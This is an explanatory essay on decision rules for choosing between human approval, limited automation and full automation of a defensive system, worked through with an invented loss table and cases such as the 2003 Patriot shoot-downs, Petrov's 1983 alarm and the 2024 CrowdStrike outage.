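# Decision rules for automating a defence that may itself cause the worst loss

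## The choice to automate under threat, with a worked example

An automated defence chooses and carries out responses to an attack without waiting for a person to approve each one. Warships have carried such systems against missiles since the 1980s, and security software blocks suspicious connections and quarantines files on its own. Defenders automate mainly to gain speed, but a fast system that acts on a bad sensor reading or malfunctions because of a flaw in its code can harm the people or machines it protects before anyone stops it.

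A defender deciding how much to automate faces two kinds of loss. *Adversary-imposed loss* is the damage an opponent does because the defender responded too slowly or not at all. *Self-inflicted failure* is the damage the defender's own automated system does by acting wrongly. More automation usually reduces adversary-imposed loss but makes self-inflicted failure more likely. The choice is hardest when self-inflicted failure is unlikely but would be much worse than any attack the defender expects.

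Automation is a matter of degree, but three options cover most of the argument. Under *human approval*, a person approves every response. Under *limited automation*, the system may take only small, reversible actions without approval, such as cutting one computer off from a network for an hour. Under *full automation*, the system may take any action without approval.

Decision theorists have several rules for this kind of choice. Expected value weighs each outcome by its probability. Minimax regret guards against the largest avoidable loss. A precautionary rule restricts an activity that might cause grave harm, even if no one has yet proven the harm or measured its probability. Robust decision-making favours an option that does acceptably in most of the futures the defender can imagine. Two people who accept the same facts can reach different answers because they use different rules.

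### What waiting for a person costs

The push to automate American air defence began with the massed kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, two air and missile defence systems that entered service in the 1980s, both have an automatic mode for raids too large for a crew to handle. In that mode the system acts without the operators' approval, though they can override it. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that work this way.

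In missile defence, the delay caused by human approval matters largely because many missiles can arrive at once. A crew that needs a few seconds per target can deal with a handful of missiles, but in a large raid some will arrive while the crew is still judging others. Militaries have kept human approval where crews have fewer targets to handle. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells over bases, automatically tracks targets and marks the airspace around friendly aircraft as off limits, but an operator still presses a button to authorise each engagement.

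Network defenders have less time. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) gives the example of an electricity grid with digital controls. A defender may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent cascading failures, while authorising that step takes minutes or longer. The example is illustrative rather than measured, but it shows how approval can arrive too late.

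Approval may also never arrive. Sophisticated malware may begin by jamming or forging the communications between a machine and the remote centre that monitors it. Kott (2023) makes this point in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* when arguing for defensive software that runs on the machine and acts by itself. A NATO research group had reached a similar view at a 2017 workshop in Prague. Its report, *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018), adds that hostile software, given time, may evade or destroy the defending programs. A slow defender may therefore lose some of its ability to respond, in addition to whatever the attacker has already damaged.

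Governments have started to act on this reasoning. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* reports that in its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promised rapid adoption of agentic AI (software that plans and acts with little supervision) for network defence. Practice in critical infrastructure is more cautious and looks much like limited automation. Yazdinejad and colleagues explain that a system might block traffic or isolate part of a network by itself, but operators would typically forbid it to alter protective relays or throw physical switches without a person's authorisation. They describe fully agentic defence as still largely conceptual.

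In nuclear missile warning, the losses from responding to a false alarm and from failing to respond to a real attack are both at their greatest. A state that sees missiles coming has minutes to respond, and if it waits it may lose the forces it needs to retaliate, so it has to decide in advance how much evidence is enough to launch. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet alert system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a first strike of only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre adds that nobody knows what the Soviet command would have done if Petrov had reported a real attack. Had the missiles been real, the time Petrov took to judge the warning would have left the command less time to respond.

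### What a system can do before a person regains control

Scharre measures the risk of automating by *damage potential*, the amount of damage an autonomous system could do, if it failed, before a human operator could take corrective action. It depends on how hazardous the task is in its setting and on how long the failure lasts. A self-driving car could do less damage on a closed track than in a crowded street, and less in either place if someone can reach the brake in time. Damage potential is roughly the rate at which a failing system does harm multiplied by the time until somebody stops it, up to the point where it runs out of ammunition, targets or reach.

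His best illustration compares three weapons that have the same flaw but could do different amounts of damage. Suppose each uses the same seeker to find enemy radars, and the seeker is equally likely in each to mistake a given friendly radar for a hostile one. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that a person has chosen, so the mistake matters only if a friendly radar is in its narrow field of view. The Harpy, a munition that circles over a wide area looking for radars, stays up for more than two and a half hours. It is more likely to come across a friendly radar, though it can destroy only one. A hypothetical drone with several missiles and no link to its controllers could keep hitting friendly radars until it ran out of missiles.

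The time until someone regains control includes the time people need to work out what is happening. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, pumps failed and automatic safety devices started up within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve had stuck open. They were present, trained and authorised to intervene, but they didn't have a correct picture of the plant. A person who only watches an automated defence may also lack a correct picture of it for much of the time when intervening could help.

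A recent case in network defence involved CrowdStrike, which sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 the company released a configuration update that crashed Windows machines, and it withdrew the update at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the fault affected 8.5 million devices in those 78 minutes, or less than 1% of all Windows machines. Recovery took much longer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the company's Windows sensors were back online on 29 July, ten days later.

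People, not a machine, decided to release that update, but the way it was distributed is relevant to the choice to automate. CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor program in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. The faulty file went through a separate channel, built for responding quickly to new threats, which had no staged release. An automatic check should have caught the error, but the check had a bug. The company also had reason to be confident, because the type of content involved had passed a stress test in March and four earlier updates of that type had worked. A staged release would have been slower, but the company would have seen a few machines crash before the update reached the rest. It has since promised to release such updates gradually.

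Identical copies of a program share the same flaws, so Scharre wants militaries to add up the potential damage from all systems of one type operating at once. People make mistakes too, but thousands of them are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. People can also stop after the first mistake. American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and both times the crews regained control and stopped the firing. Scharre thinks a version that nobody could stop might well have shot down many more.

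The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System was a small American munition that could search about 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack whatever matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but CNAS reports that the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially over larger areas and longer flights. A data link to a human operator would have dealt with the problem, but it would have added cost and created new weaknesses for an enemy to exploit.

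### Errors, probabilities and losses

A warning system can make two kinds of error. A *missed attack* is a failure to respond to a real attack, and a *false alarm* is a response when there is no attack. With a given set of sensors, a defender can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other, because a system that reacts to weaker signals will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. To reduce both, the defender needs better evidence, which usually takes time to gather. Human approval is useful largely because it provides that time and adds a person's knowledge of things the sensors do not measure.

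False alarms and self-inflicted failures overlap but are not the same. The second Patriot shoot-down of 2003 began as a false alarm, when the battery registered an incoming missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to readiness without realising or remembering that it was in an automatic firing mode. It fired a missile that killed the pilot of a US Navy fighter. But a system can also respond badly to a real intrusion, for example by deleting software that the defender needs, and the CrowdStrike outage involved no alarm at all.

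Decision theorists say that a choice involves *risk* when the parties know the probabilities, as a casino does at roulette, and *deep uncertainty* when they do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the right model of the situation. (Engineers, and Scharre with them, use "risk" more loosely, for the probability and severity of a failure taken together.) The physicist Richard Feynman found something close to deep uncertainty at NASA after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ran from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers, and a thousandfold disagreement can change a decision completely.

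A distribution of losses has a *fat tail* when extreme losses are common enough to dominate the average. Human height has no such tail, so adding the tallest person alive to a group of a thousand barely changes the group's average height. Losses from wars or epidemics do, since a single event can outweigh decades of smaller ones. When the tail is fat, the average of a few quiet years is a poor guide to the true average, because most of the expected loss comes from events that have not yet happened.

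*Irreversibility* can describe a loss or a decision. A loss is irreversible when nobody can recover from it. Most of the computers that crashed in July 2024 were working again within ten days, but the deaths of the airmen in the Patriot shoot-downs were irreversible. A decision is irreversible when nobody can undo it, and a decision to automate can gradually become irreversible without any accident. If a company lets its analysts go and rebuilds its network around an automated defence, it may have no one left some years later who could run the defence by hand. A reversible decision can also cause an irreversible loss. For example, a defender may be able to switch off a system the day after it destroys something irreplaceable.

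### The worked example

A network defender has to choose one of the three options for the coming year. The defender can't control whether a serious attack comes or whether the automated system has a fault that will show itself during the year. These two factors give four possible states of the world. The table lists the loss from each option in each state, in arbitrary units. The numbers are invented to show how the rules work and are not estimates for a real network.

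| State of the world | Human approval | Limited automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, sound system | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Attack, sound system | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| No attack, faulty system | 0 | 50 | 10,000 |
| Attack, faulty system | 100 | 150 | 10,100 |

The row for an attack on a sound system shows the reason to automate. If people deliberate over each response, the intruder keeps working in the meantime and the defender loses 100. Letting the system take small steps alone reduces the loss to 40, and letting it do anything reduces it to 10. In a quiet year with a sound system, limited automation still brings a loss of 2 for upkeep, because somebody has to police the line between small and large actions and make sure the small ones can be reversed, which neither of the other options requires.

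In the two rows for a faulty system, the losses depend on the system's damage potential. With limited automation, the fault does 50 units of harm because the system can take only small actions, which people can undo. With full automation, it does 10,000 units, a hundred times the loss from an attack when the defender relies on human approval. An attack in the same year adds its full 100 units to the damage from the fault, giving totals of 150 and 10,100 in the last row.

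The chance of an attack during the year is 20%. The chance of a fault, written *q*, is disputed, much as the shuttle's failure rate was. If attacks and faults are independent, the probabilities of the four states, in the order of the table, are

0.8 × (1 − *q*), 0.2 × (1 − *q*), 0.8 × *q* and 0.2 × *q*.

For *q* = 1 in 1,000, the four probabilities are 79.92%, 19.98%, 0.08% and 0.02%. The same *q* applies to limited and full automation, as if both used the same program with different permissions.

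Three simplifications keep the table small, and each favours one of the options. The first is that people always catch the fault under human approval, so a faulty system adds nothing to the loss the attacker causes. Real people are less reliable. In the first Patriot shoot-down of 2003, the battery misidentified a British Tornado as a missile, the device that should have identified the aircraft as friendly failed, and the operator, whose approval was required, approved the launch. People also make errors when the machine is not at fault. CNAS attributes the USS Vincennes's destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988, with 290 people aboard, to the mental overload of the ship's commanders. Kott goes further and doubts that a person who intervenes in a fast-moving cyber defence is likely to help at all. He thinks people should shape the system beforehand, through its goals, training examples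 and tests, and adjust it afterwards. If he is right, the zero in the third row understates the loss under human approval, though it would take a great many human errors to bring the figure near 10,000.

The example also assumes that a faulty system gives no protection against attack. This overstates the loss under automation, since a program with a defect in one routine may still stop intruders with the others. If a faulty system kept all its protection, the last row would read 90 for limited automation and 10,010 for full automation. The correction is large for limited automation but trivial for full automation, where the fault itself causes almost all of the loss.

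The third simplification is that faults and attacks are independent. An intelligent opponent has good reason to cause faults, and Scharre lists ways to do it: hacking the system, spoofing it (sending it false data), or learning its habits and provoking it into a response that suits the attacker. Suppose *q* is 1% and attackers cause every fault. The probability of an attack and a fault in the same year is then 1%, rather than the 0.2% it would be under independence. This alone barely changes the expected loss from full automation, which loses about 10,000 when there is a fault, with or without an attack. An opponent who can trigger faults at will does more harm by raising *q* itself.

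## Expected value: weighing both losses by their probability

The expected value of an option is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. When the outcomes are losses, as in the worked example, this sum is an expected loss, and a defender who follows the rule chooses the option with the smallest expected loss. The calculation counts a loss the same whether an intruder or the defender's own software causes it.

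### Break-even failure probabilities

Under human approval, the defender loses 100 in a year with an attack and nothing in a year without one. The expected loss is therefore 0.2 × 100 = 20, whatever the chance of a fault, *q*.

Under limited automation, the defender expects to lose 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 40 = 9.6 if the system is sound and 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 150 = 70 if it is faulty. Weighting these two figures by 1 − *q* and *q* gives an expected loss of

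9.6 × (1 − *q*) + 70 × *q* = 9.6 + 60.4*q*.

The same steps for full automation give 2 with a sound system and 10,020 with a faulty one, and the expected loss is

2 × (1 − *q*) + 10,020 × *q* = 2 + 10,018*q*.

The *break-even failure probability* of two options is the value of *q* at which their expected losses are equal. For full and limited automation, it is 7.6 ÷ 9,957.6, or about 1 in 1,300. For limited automation and human approval, it is 10.4 ÷ 60.4, or about 17%. Full automation is therefore best when *q* is below about 1 in 1,300, limited automation from there to about 17%, and human approval above that.

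| Chance of a fault, *q* | Human approval | Limited automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 9.60 | 2.10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 9.66 | 12.02 |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 10.20 | 102.18 |
| 1 in 5 | 20 | 21.68 | 2,005.60 |

The rows for 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 use the estimates of shuttle failure that Feynman heard from NASA's managers and engineers, respectively. A defender who used the managers' estimate would automate fully, but with the engineers' estimate, the expected loss from full automation is ten times that from limited automation.

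Reducing the damage a faulty system can do strengthens the case for full automation more than a greater threat does. If an attack were certain rather than 20% likely, the break-even point between limited and full automation would rise only to about 1 in 330. If a fault under full automation caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 10,000, the break-even point would be about 1 in 126, so the defender could accept a system ten times as likely to fail. This favours spending money on limiting the damage a system can do, perhaps by capping how many machines it can shut down in an hour.

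The break-even point also depends on which other options exist. If an attack moves so fast or goes so deep that small reversible steps do nothing against it, the defender has to choose between human approval and full automation, which break even at about 1 in 560. When limited automation is also available, full automation has to be more than twice as reliable to be worth choosing.

One simplification in the example affects the break-even point between limited automation and human approval. That point would move from about 17% to about 21% if a faulty system kept all its protection against attack. The break-even point near 1 in 1,300 would hardly change.

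### Why its supporters think the rule binds everyone

Many decision theorists think a defender who departs from expected value is inconsistent, however good the motive. The classic argument, in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), starts from conditions on a person's preferences between gambles. The person can rank any two gambles, and the rankings never run in a circle. If they prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as B (continuity). If they prefer A to B, they also prefer a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B when the two gambles are otherwise the same (independence). Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that anyone who meets these conditions behaves as if they gave each outcome a number, its *utility*, and chose the gamble with the highest expected utility.

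That argument takes the probabilities as given, so it is little help when *q* is in dispute. Leonard Savage removed the assumption in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He put conditions on choices between actions whose results depend on the state of the world, and proved that a person who meets them acts as if they had their own utilities and probabilities. His best-known condition, the sure-thing principle, is that a state of the world in which two options do equally well should not affect the choice between them. In the worked example, human approval and full automation both lose nothing in a year with no attack and a sound system. If an unrelated expense added 5 units to both losses in such a year, it would be odd for the defender to switch from one option to the other.

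These theorems are about utility, so the losses in the table have to express how bad the defender considers each outcome. Suppose a fault costs a hundred times as much money as a slow response but would ruin the defender, who considers it a thousand times as bad. The entry should then be 100,000, and the break-even point falls to about 1 in 13,000. Supporters of expected value think caution belongs in these figures and needs no separate rule. The continuity condition does limit how far caution can go, because it implies that some chance of even the worst loss is small enough to accept. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, observes that people do trade some risk of death against other things they value. (Some models of extreme losses still produce an infinite expected loss, a difficulty that comes from fat tails.)

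Supporters also defend the equal treatment of equal losses. If a hospital's computers stop for a day, its patients are just as badly off whether an intruder or the hospital's own security software caused the outage. Suppose a defender counts self-inflicted damage double, perhaps because it would be embarrassing. Limited and full automation then break even when the chance of a fault is about 1 in 2,600. If the true chance is 1 in 2,000, this defender chooses limited automation. The people who depend on the network then face an expected loss of 9.63 units, instead of 7.01 under full automation.

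Some people reply that harming someone is worse than failing to prevent an equal harm, and the law often treats it that way. A supporter of expected value can partly agree, because a fault may lead to lawsuits and lost trust, which the defender should add to the loss. But this does not satisfy someone who thinks doing harm is worse in itself, and the theorems can't settle the matter because they allow a person to value outcomes in any consistent way.

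The argument that rival rules rely on hidden probabilities goes back to the economist Milton Friedman, whom Phillips-Robins quotes as saying that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". A commuter may say that nobody can estimate the probability of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but still takes the train, and would stay at home if an attack seemed more than negligibly likely. By the same reasoning, a defender who accepts the losses in the table and chooses limited automation acts as if *q* lay between 1 in 1,300 and 17%.

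A *Dutch book* argument goes further and is meant to show that people who ignore the laws of probability can be led into a certain loss. Suppose a defender will pay 30 for a ticket worth 100 if the system has a fault this year, and 80 for a ticket worth 100 if it does not. A defender who buys both tickets spends 110 and gets back 100, whatever happens. The defender could refuse such bets, and many critics find it far-fetched that a rational person must always take one side. Phillips-Robins concedes that people can decline a bet, but they still have to make decisions. A policymaker who does nothing has still chosen a policy, and a defender who puts off automating has chosen to keep human approval for now.

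This is a good argument that a defender cannot avoid the gamble, but a weaker one about *q*. A person using minimax regret could also choose limited automation without a view about *q*. An observer could describe that choice with a probability, but that would not make the probability reasonable. The argument is stronger against precautionary rules that apply only when a danger is plausible enough. Phillips-Robins points out that someone has to set the threshold, and that it may need to differ between dangers. A 0.01% risk of a nuclear plant accident might be acceptable even if a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen leaking from a laboratory is not. Anyone who can set such thresholds is already using probabilities, and he thinks they might as well also compare the costs and benefits.

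### When to act on a single alarm

The same rule applies to whether a system should respond to a particular alarm. Let *a* be the share of alarms that come from real attacks. Let *B* be the loss that a response prevents if the attack is real, and *C* the loss it causes if there is no attack. Before anyone examines the alarm's details, the odds of an attack are *a* to 1 − *a*.

The details change those odds. The *likelihood ratio* of a signal is the chance of seeing that signal if there is an attack, divided by the chance of seeing it if there is none. By Bayes' rule, the new odds of an attack are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. Responding has the lower expected loss when the new odds, multiplied by *B*, exceed *C*. Rearranging gives the test: respond if

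likelihood ratio > ((1 − *a*) ÷ *a*) × (*C* ÷ *B*).

The likelihood ratio must exceed the odds against an attack, multiplied by the loss a false response causes and divided by the loss a true response prevents.

Suppose 1 alarm in 1,000 comes from a real attack, so the odds against an attack are 999 to 1. A drastic response to a real attack reduces the loss by 90, from 100 under human approval to 10 under full automation. Suppose also that a drastic response to a false alarm causes a loss of 10,000, the same as a fault in the worked example. The likelihood ratio must then exceed 999 × 10,000 ÷ 90 = 111,000 to justify a drastic response. Even if every real attack produced the signal, the system should act only if fewer than 1 false alarm in 111,000 produced it too. The probability that the attack was real would then be more than 99%.

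A small, reversible response needs much weaker evidence. If it causes a loss of 50 when mistaken and prevents a loss of 60 when right, the ratio need only exceed about 830. The same evidence can therefore justify cutting one computer off from the network but fall far short of justifying a shutdown of the whole network. This is the case for limited automation at the level of single alarms, and it holds even if the software judges small actions no better than large ones.

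Petrov's reasoning in 1983 was close to a likelihood-ratio test. A real attack was unlikely to produce a signal of only five missiles, so a malfunction could be the better explanation even if malfunctions were rare.

A sensor with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 is far too weak to justify the drastic response by itself, but two such sensors with independent errors have a combined ratio of a million, because their ratios multiply. If the same harmless event can trigger both, the combined ratio could be little higher than 1,000. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault defeats several safeguards that people had assumed to be independent.

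### Four policies for launching nuclear missiles

The American military has planned for fast nuclear strikes since the Soviet Union and then China began building nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive (2019), planners marked air defences, command centres, and missile and air bases as "time urgent" targets, which they wanted to be able to strike as soon as warning arrived.

Launch policies differ in how much evidence a state needs before it fires. *Launch on warning* means firing when one type of sensor, such as infrared satellites, reports an attack. *Launch under attack* means firing only when two independent types of sensor, such as satellites and ground radar, both report one. *Launch on attack assessment*, as the American military generally uses the term, adds a judgement of the attack's size and aims. *Launch on impact* means waiting until warheads have landed. Not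 all writers define these terms the same way.

Paté‐Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compared all four policies. They modelled the American command system as a chain of sensors, communication links and computers, any of which could malfunction, and included the authorisation steps that a launch requires. For each policy, they set out to compute the probability of an accidental nuclear strike (the false alarm) and the probability of being unable to respond (the missed attack), either because the command system malfunctioned or because the attack had destroyed part of the forces. They called their analysis of how many weapons would survive a first strike "very crude".

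Paté‐Cornell and Neu took launch on impact as the starting point and examined how both errors vary under the other policies. A state that waits for impact has evidence that hardly any sensor fault could imitate, but it may have lost missiles and command posts by then. Launching earlier keeps more of the force usable but relies on weaker evidence. They concluded that their method gives a good grasp of some of the issues. This modest claim is appropriate because parts of the model were rough.

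Comparing policies by expected value requires the chance of a real attack and the loss from each error, as well as the probability of each error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 a year and that launching earlier would raise the chance of being able to respond from 60% to 90%. Launching earlier then lowers the annual chance of failing to respond to an attack by 3 in 10,000. If both errors are equally bad, the policy is worth adopting only if it adds less than 3 in 10,000 to the annual chance of an accidental strike. If an accidental strike is ten times as bad, since it could start a war that nobody intended, the limit is 3 in 100,000. The calculation treats the chance of attack as fixed, although a state keeps the ability to retaliate mainly to make an attack less likely.

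Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) later built a more detailed model of one side of this trade-off, the risk that the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack. They used fault trees, which map the combinations of failures that lead to an accident, and assumed that false alarms occur at random around an average rate. The model can also estimate how much a proposed safeguard would reduce the risk, so it is useful for choosing between safeguards even when the total risk is uncertain.

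### When nobody knows the probability

The standard way to apply expected value under deep uncertainty is to list the models that might be right, give each a probability and average over them. Suppose one team puts the chance of a fault at 1 in 100, another puts it at 1 in 100,000, and the defender has no reason to trust either team more. The average is then about 1 in 200. At that probability, full automation has an expected loss of about 52 and limited automation about 9.9, so limited automation is the better choice.

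The pessimistic team has far more influence on this average. Full automation has the lower expected loss only if the defender is more than 92% confident in the optimistic team. Because the losses are so unequal, even an 8% probability of a bad model is enough to decide the matter, although people sometimes criticise expected value for neglecting unlikely disasters.

The rule can also be used to calculate the value of learning more. If the defender could learn which team was right before choosing, they would choose limited automation half the time, with an expected loss of 10.2, and full automation the other half, with an expected loss of 2.1. The average is about 6.15, compared with 9.9 without the information, so a test that settled the question would be worth up to 3.75 units. An imperfect test would be worth less, and a test whose result could not change the choice would be worth nothing.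 A defender who keeps human approval while the test runs can still automate later.

Many people are unwilling to average in this way. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, describes the classic experiment. One urn holds half red balls and half blue, and another holds both colours in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the known urn, whichever colour they must bet on. This conflicts with Savage's conditions, because preferring the known urn for red implies a belief that the other urn is less than half red, and preferring it for blue implies a belief that the other is more than half red.

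Farber concedes that this may be irrational in a laboratory, where people know exactly what the urns can contain, but he thinks it can be reasonable elsewhere. If two models of a situation disagree completely, probably nobody understands the situation, and the truth may differ from both, as if the urn held green balls that neither model allowed for. In the defender's case, both teams may have overlooked the way the system will actually fail, and averaging their figures would not correct for that. A follower of Savage would add a third model for unforeseen failures and give it some weight, which is consistent, but there would be little evidence for the weight chosen.

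Farber favours *α-maxmin*, a method that needs fewer probabilities. The decision-maker works out how well each option does under the most and the least favourable models, then takes a weighted average of the two results, with weight α on the worse result. The weight measures pessimism, and Farber likes that politicians and the public can understand it and argue about it.

With the defender's two teams, though, α-maxmin and expected value use the same arithmetic. The estimate of 1 in 100 is the worse model for both kinds of automation, so α plays the same role as that model's probability. Full automation scores better only if α is below about 7.5%, the same limit as before. Phillips-Robins's point about hidden probabilities therefore holds in this case. The methods differ when the worst model is not the same for every option, because α-maxmin then gives the extra weight to different models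 and no single set of probabilities matches the scores.

### False precision and the American rules

Farber and Phillips-Robins were both writing about *Circular A-4*, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) guidance that tells American agencies how to analyse the costs and benefits of new regulations. In 1981, Ronald Reagan required cost-benefit analysis for major rules. Bill Clinton's 1993 order kept the requirement and told agencies to also consider costs and benefits that are hard to quantify.

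Farber objects that some catastrophes, such as runaway AI and climate tipping points, have no track record from which to estimate a probability. A precise figure for such an event may be only a guess. The 2003 version of the circular lets agencies present scenarios without saying how likely each one is, but he complains that it doesn't explain how to build them or what to do with the results. Phillips-Robins quotes a blunter sceptic, the philosopher Jon Elster, who says a political scientist could be made to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000 but doubts that anyone would act on it.

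Phillips-Robins replies that people can't avoid making estimates of some kind, so they should try to make better ones. The biases that distort probability estimates also distort the intuitions behind a precautionary rule. But when a result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, he wants agencies to treat it as a suggestion and make a convincing case in words as well. He also cautions, on statistical grounds, that the larger and more speculative a claimed effect is, the more likely the estimate is to be wrong.

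OMB replaced the circular in November 2023. During the consultation, LawAI, the institute that published both papers, had asked OMB to include catastrophic and existential risks in the analysis. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the new version and reinstate the 2003 text (*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). OMB did so that February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025). Agencies are therefore using the guidance that Farber and Phillips-Robins wanted to amend.

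It is uncertain how much that guidance still matters. Trump's order also requires agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one and to offset the new rule's costs. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that this effectively replaces the cost-benefit test for new rules, although Clinton's order remains in effect. The circular also covers only formal rulemaking, so it would not apply to many decisions to automate a defence, such as when an agency buys automated protection for its own network.

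The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has since raised the objection of false precision about air pollution, a much better documented danger. In January 2026 it said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone while it looked for other methods. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency's reason was that the figures conveyed more certainty than they deserved. McCabe (2026), who helped write such rules at the EPA under President Obama, replies in *EPA’s new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer* that officials now have no clear way to compare health benefits with the costs to industry. Mondaq's commentary argues that the criticism is overblown, because the Clean Air Act tells the agency to set standards without weighing industry's costs against monetised health benefits.

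McCabe's point applies to the choice to automate. A defender may have good records of the losses from slow responses and none of what a faulty automated system would do. Leaving out the second figure because nobody can measure it amounts to setting *q* to zero. Full automation then appears better, with an expected loss of 2 against 20 for human approval. A rough estimate of *q* with a wide range would be less misleading than omitting it.

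Break-even analysis removes part of the difficulty, because the defender needs to know only whether *q* is above or below about 1 in 1,300. The 2003 circular recommends a similar exercise for effects that agencies can't quantify. If every serious estimate lies between 1 in 50 and 1 in 500, the disagreement doesn't matter and limited automation is best. But if the estimates run from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, as they did for the space shuttle, they fall on both sides of the break-even point, and the choice depends on how much weight the defender gives each.

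## Minimax regret: limiting the largest avoidable loss

When serious estimates of *q* fall on both sides of the break-even point, a defender may want a rule that does not use *q*, such as *minimax regret*. An option's *regret* in a given state of the world is its loss minus the loss from the best option in that state, or the loss the defender could have avoided by knowing the state in advance. Under minimax regret, the defender finds each option's largest regret across all states and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

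### The regret table

To turn the losses in the worked example into regrets, subtract the smallest loss in each row from every entry in the row.

| State of the world | Smallest loss | Regret: human approval | Regret: limited automation | Regret: full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, sound system | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Attack, sound system | 10 | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| No attack, faulty system | 0 | 0 | 50 | 10,000 |
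| Attack, faulty system | 100 | 0 | 50 | 10,000 |
| **Largest regret** | | **90** | **50** | **10,000** |

Limited automation has the lowest figure in the bottom row, so the defender chooses it. In the row for an attack on a faulty system, the subtraction removes 100 units that the attacker would have inflicted under any option. Anderson and Zachary (2022) count this as an advantage in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*. If every option does badly in some disaster, a planner who looks only at the worst total loss may choose based on a tiny difference within that disaster, whereas regret gives weight to the states in which the choice matters.

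Neither *q* nor the chance of an attack enters the calculation, so a fault with a probability of one in a billion counts as much as one with a probability of one in ten. At one in a billion, full automation has an expected loss of about 2 and limited automation 9.6. By choosing limited automation, the defender accepts an extra 7.6 units of expected loss a year to avoid a loss that would happen about once in a billion years. At a *q* of one in five, human approval has the lowest expected loss, but the minimax regret choice is still limited automation.

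The likelihood of a fault affects the result only when the defender is certain whether one can occur. If the defender knew that no fault could occur, the two rows for a faulty system would drop out and full automation would have no regret. The defender therefore has to decide whether to include a remote failure in the list of possibilities, and this decision largely replaces the estimate of *q* used under expected value.

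The effect is stronger when only human approval and full automation are available. Their largest regrets are 90 and 10,000, so the defender keeps human approval. If an attack causes a loss of *A* under human approval, the regret of human approval is *A* − 10. The largest regret of full automation stays at 10,000, because a fault adds that much to the loss whatever the attacker does. The defender therefore switches to full automation only when *A* exceeds 10,010. Just below that point, at *A* = 10,000, human approval has an expected loss of 2,000. Full automation has an expected loss of about 2 if *q* is one in a million, but the defender still rejects it. That is hard to justify for anyone with good evidence that *q* is so small, though the usual case for minimax regret rests on the assumption that nobody has such evidence.

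### Savage's review and Manski's argument

Minimax regret comes from Savage's 1951 review of a book by the statistician Abraham Wald. The book, published in 1950, set out a general theory of decisions without probabilities, built on choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) recounts Savage's complaint that Wald had confused two meanings of "loss", a bad result and a result worse than the best available. Savage thought minimising the largest bad result was ultra-pessimistic, so he measured loss relative to the best available action instead. He later half-heartedly renamed it regret.

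Savage defended the rule for groups. He thought one person always has some opinion about the probabilities and can use expected value. Members of a group who must act together may have different opinions, with no reason to favour one member's. The rule then keeps "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion" as small as possible.

The two teams that put the chance of a fault at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 are such a group. The optimistic team prefers full automation and expects to lose 7.5 units more under limited automation and 17.9 more under human approval. The pessimistic team prefers limited automation and expects to lose 9.8 more under human approval and 92 more under full automation. The compromise is limited automation, which can be chosen without deciding how far to trust each team, because neither expects to lose over 7.5 units more with it than with its own first choice.

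Savage later changed his mind, and by 1961 he was a committed advocate of subjective probability. Giocoli quotes him calling the minimax theory of statistics an "acknowledged failure".

The economist Charles Manski has argued for minimax regret since the early 2000s, mainly in work on choosing treatments and policies from incomplete data. He and Jeff Dominitz restate the argument in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025, revised May 2026). The paper is about missing data and whether AI will handle it better than people do. Their argument applies to any decision without credible probabilities, though they do not discuss defence.

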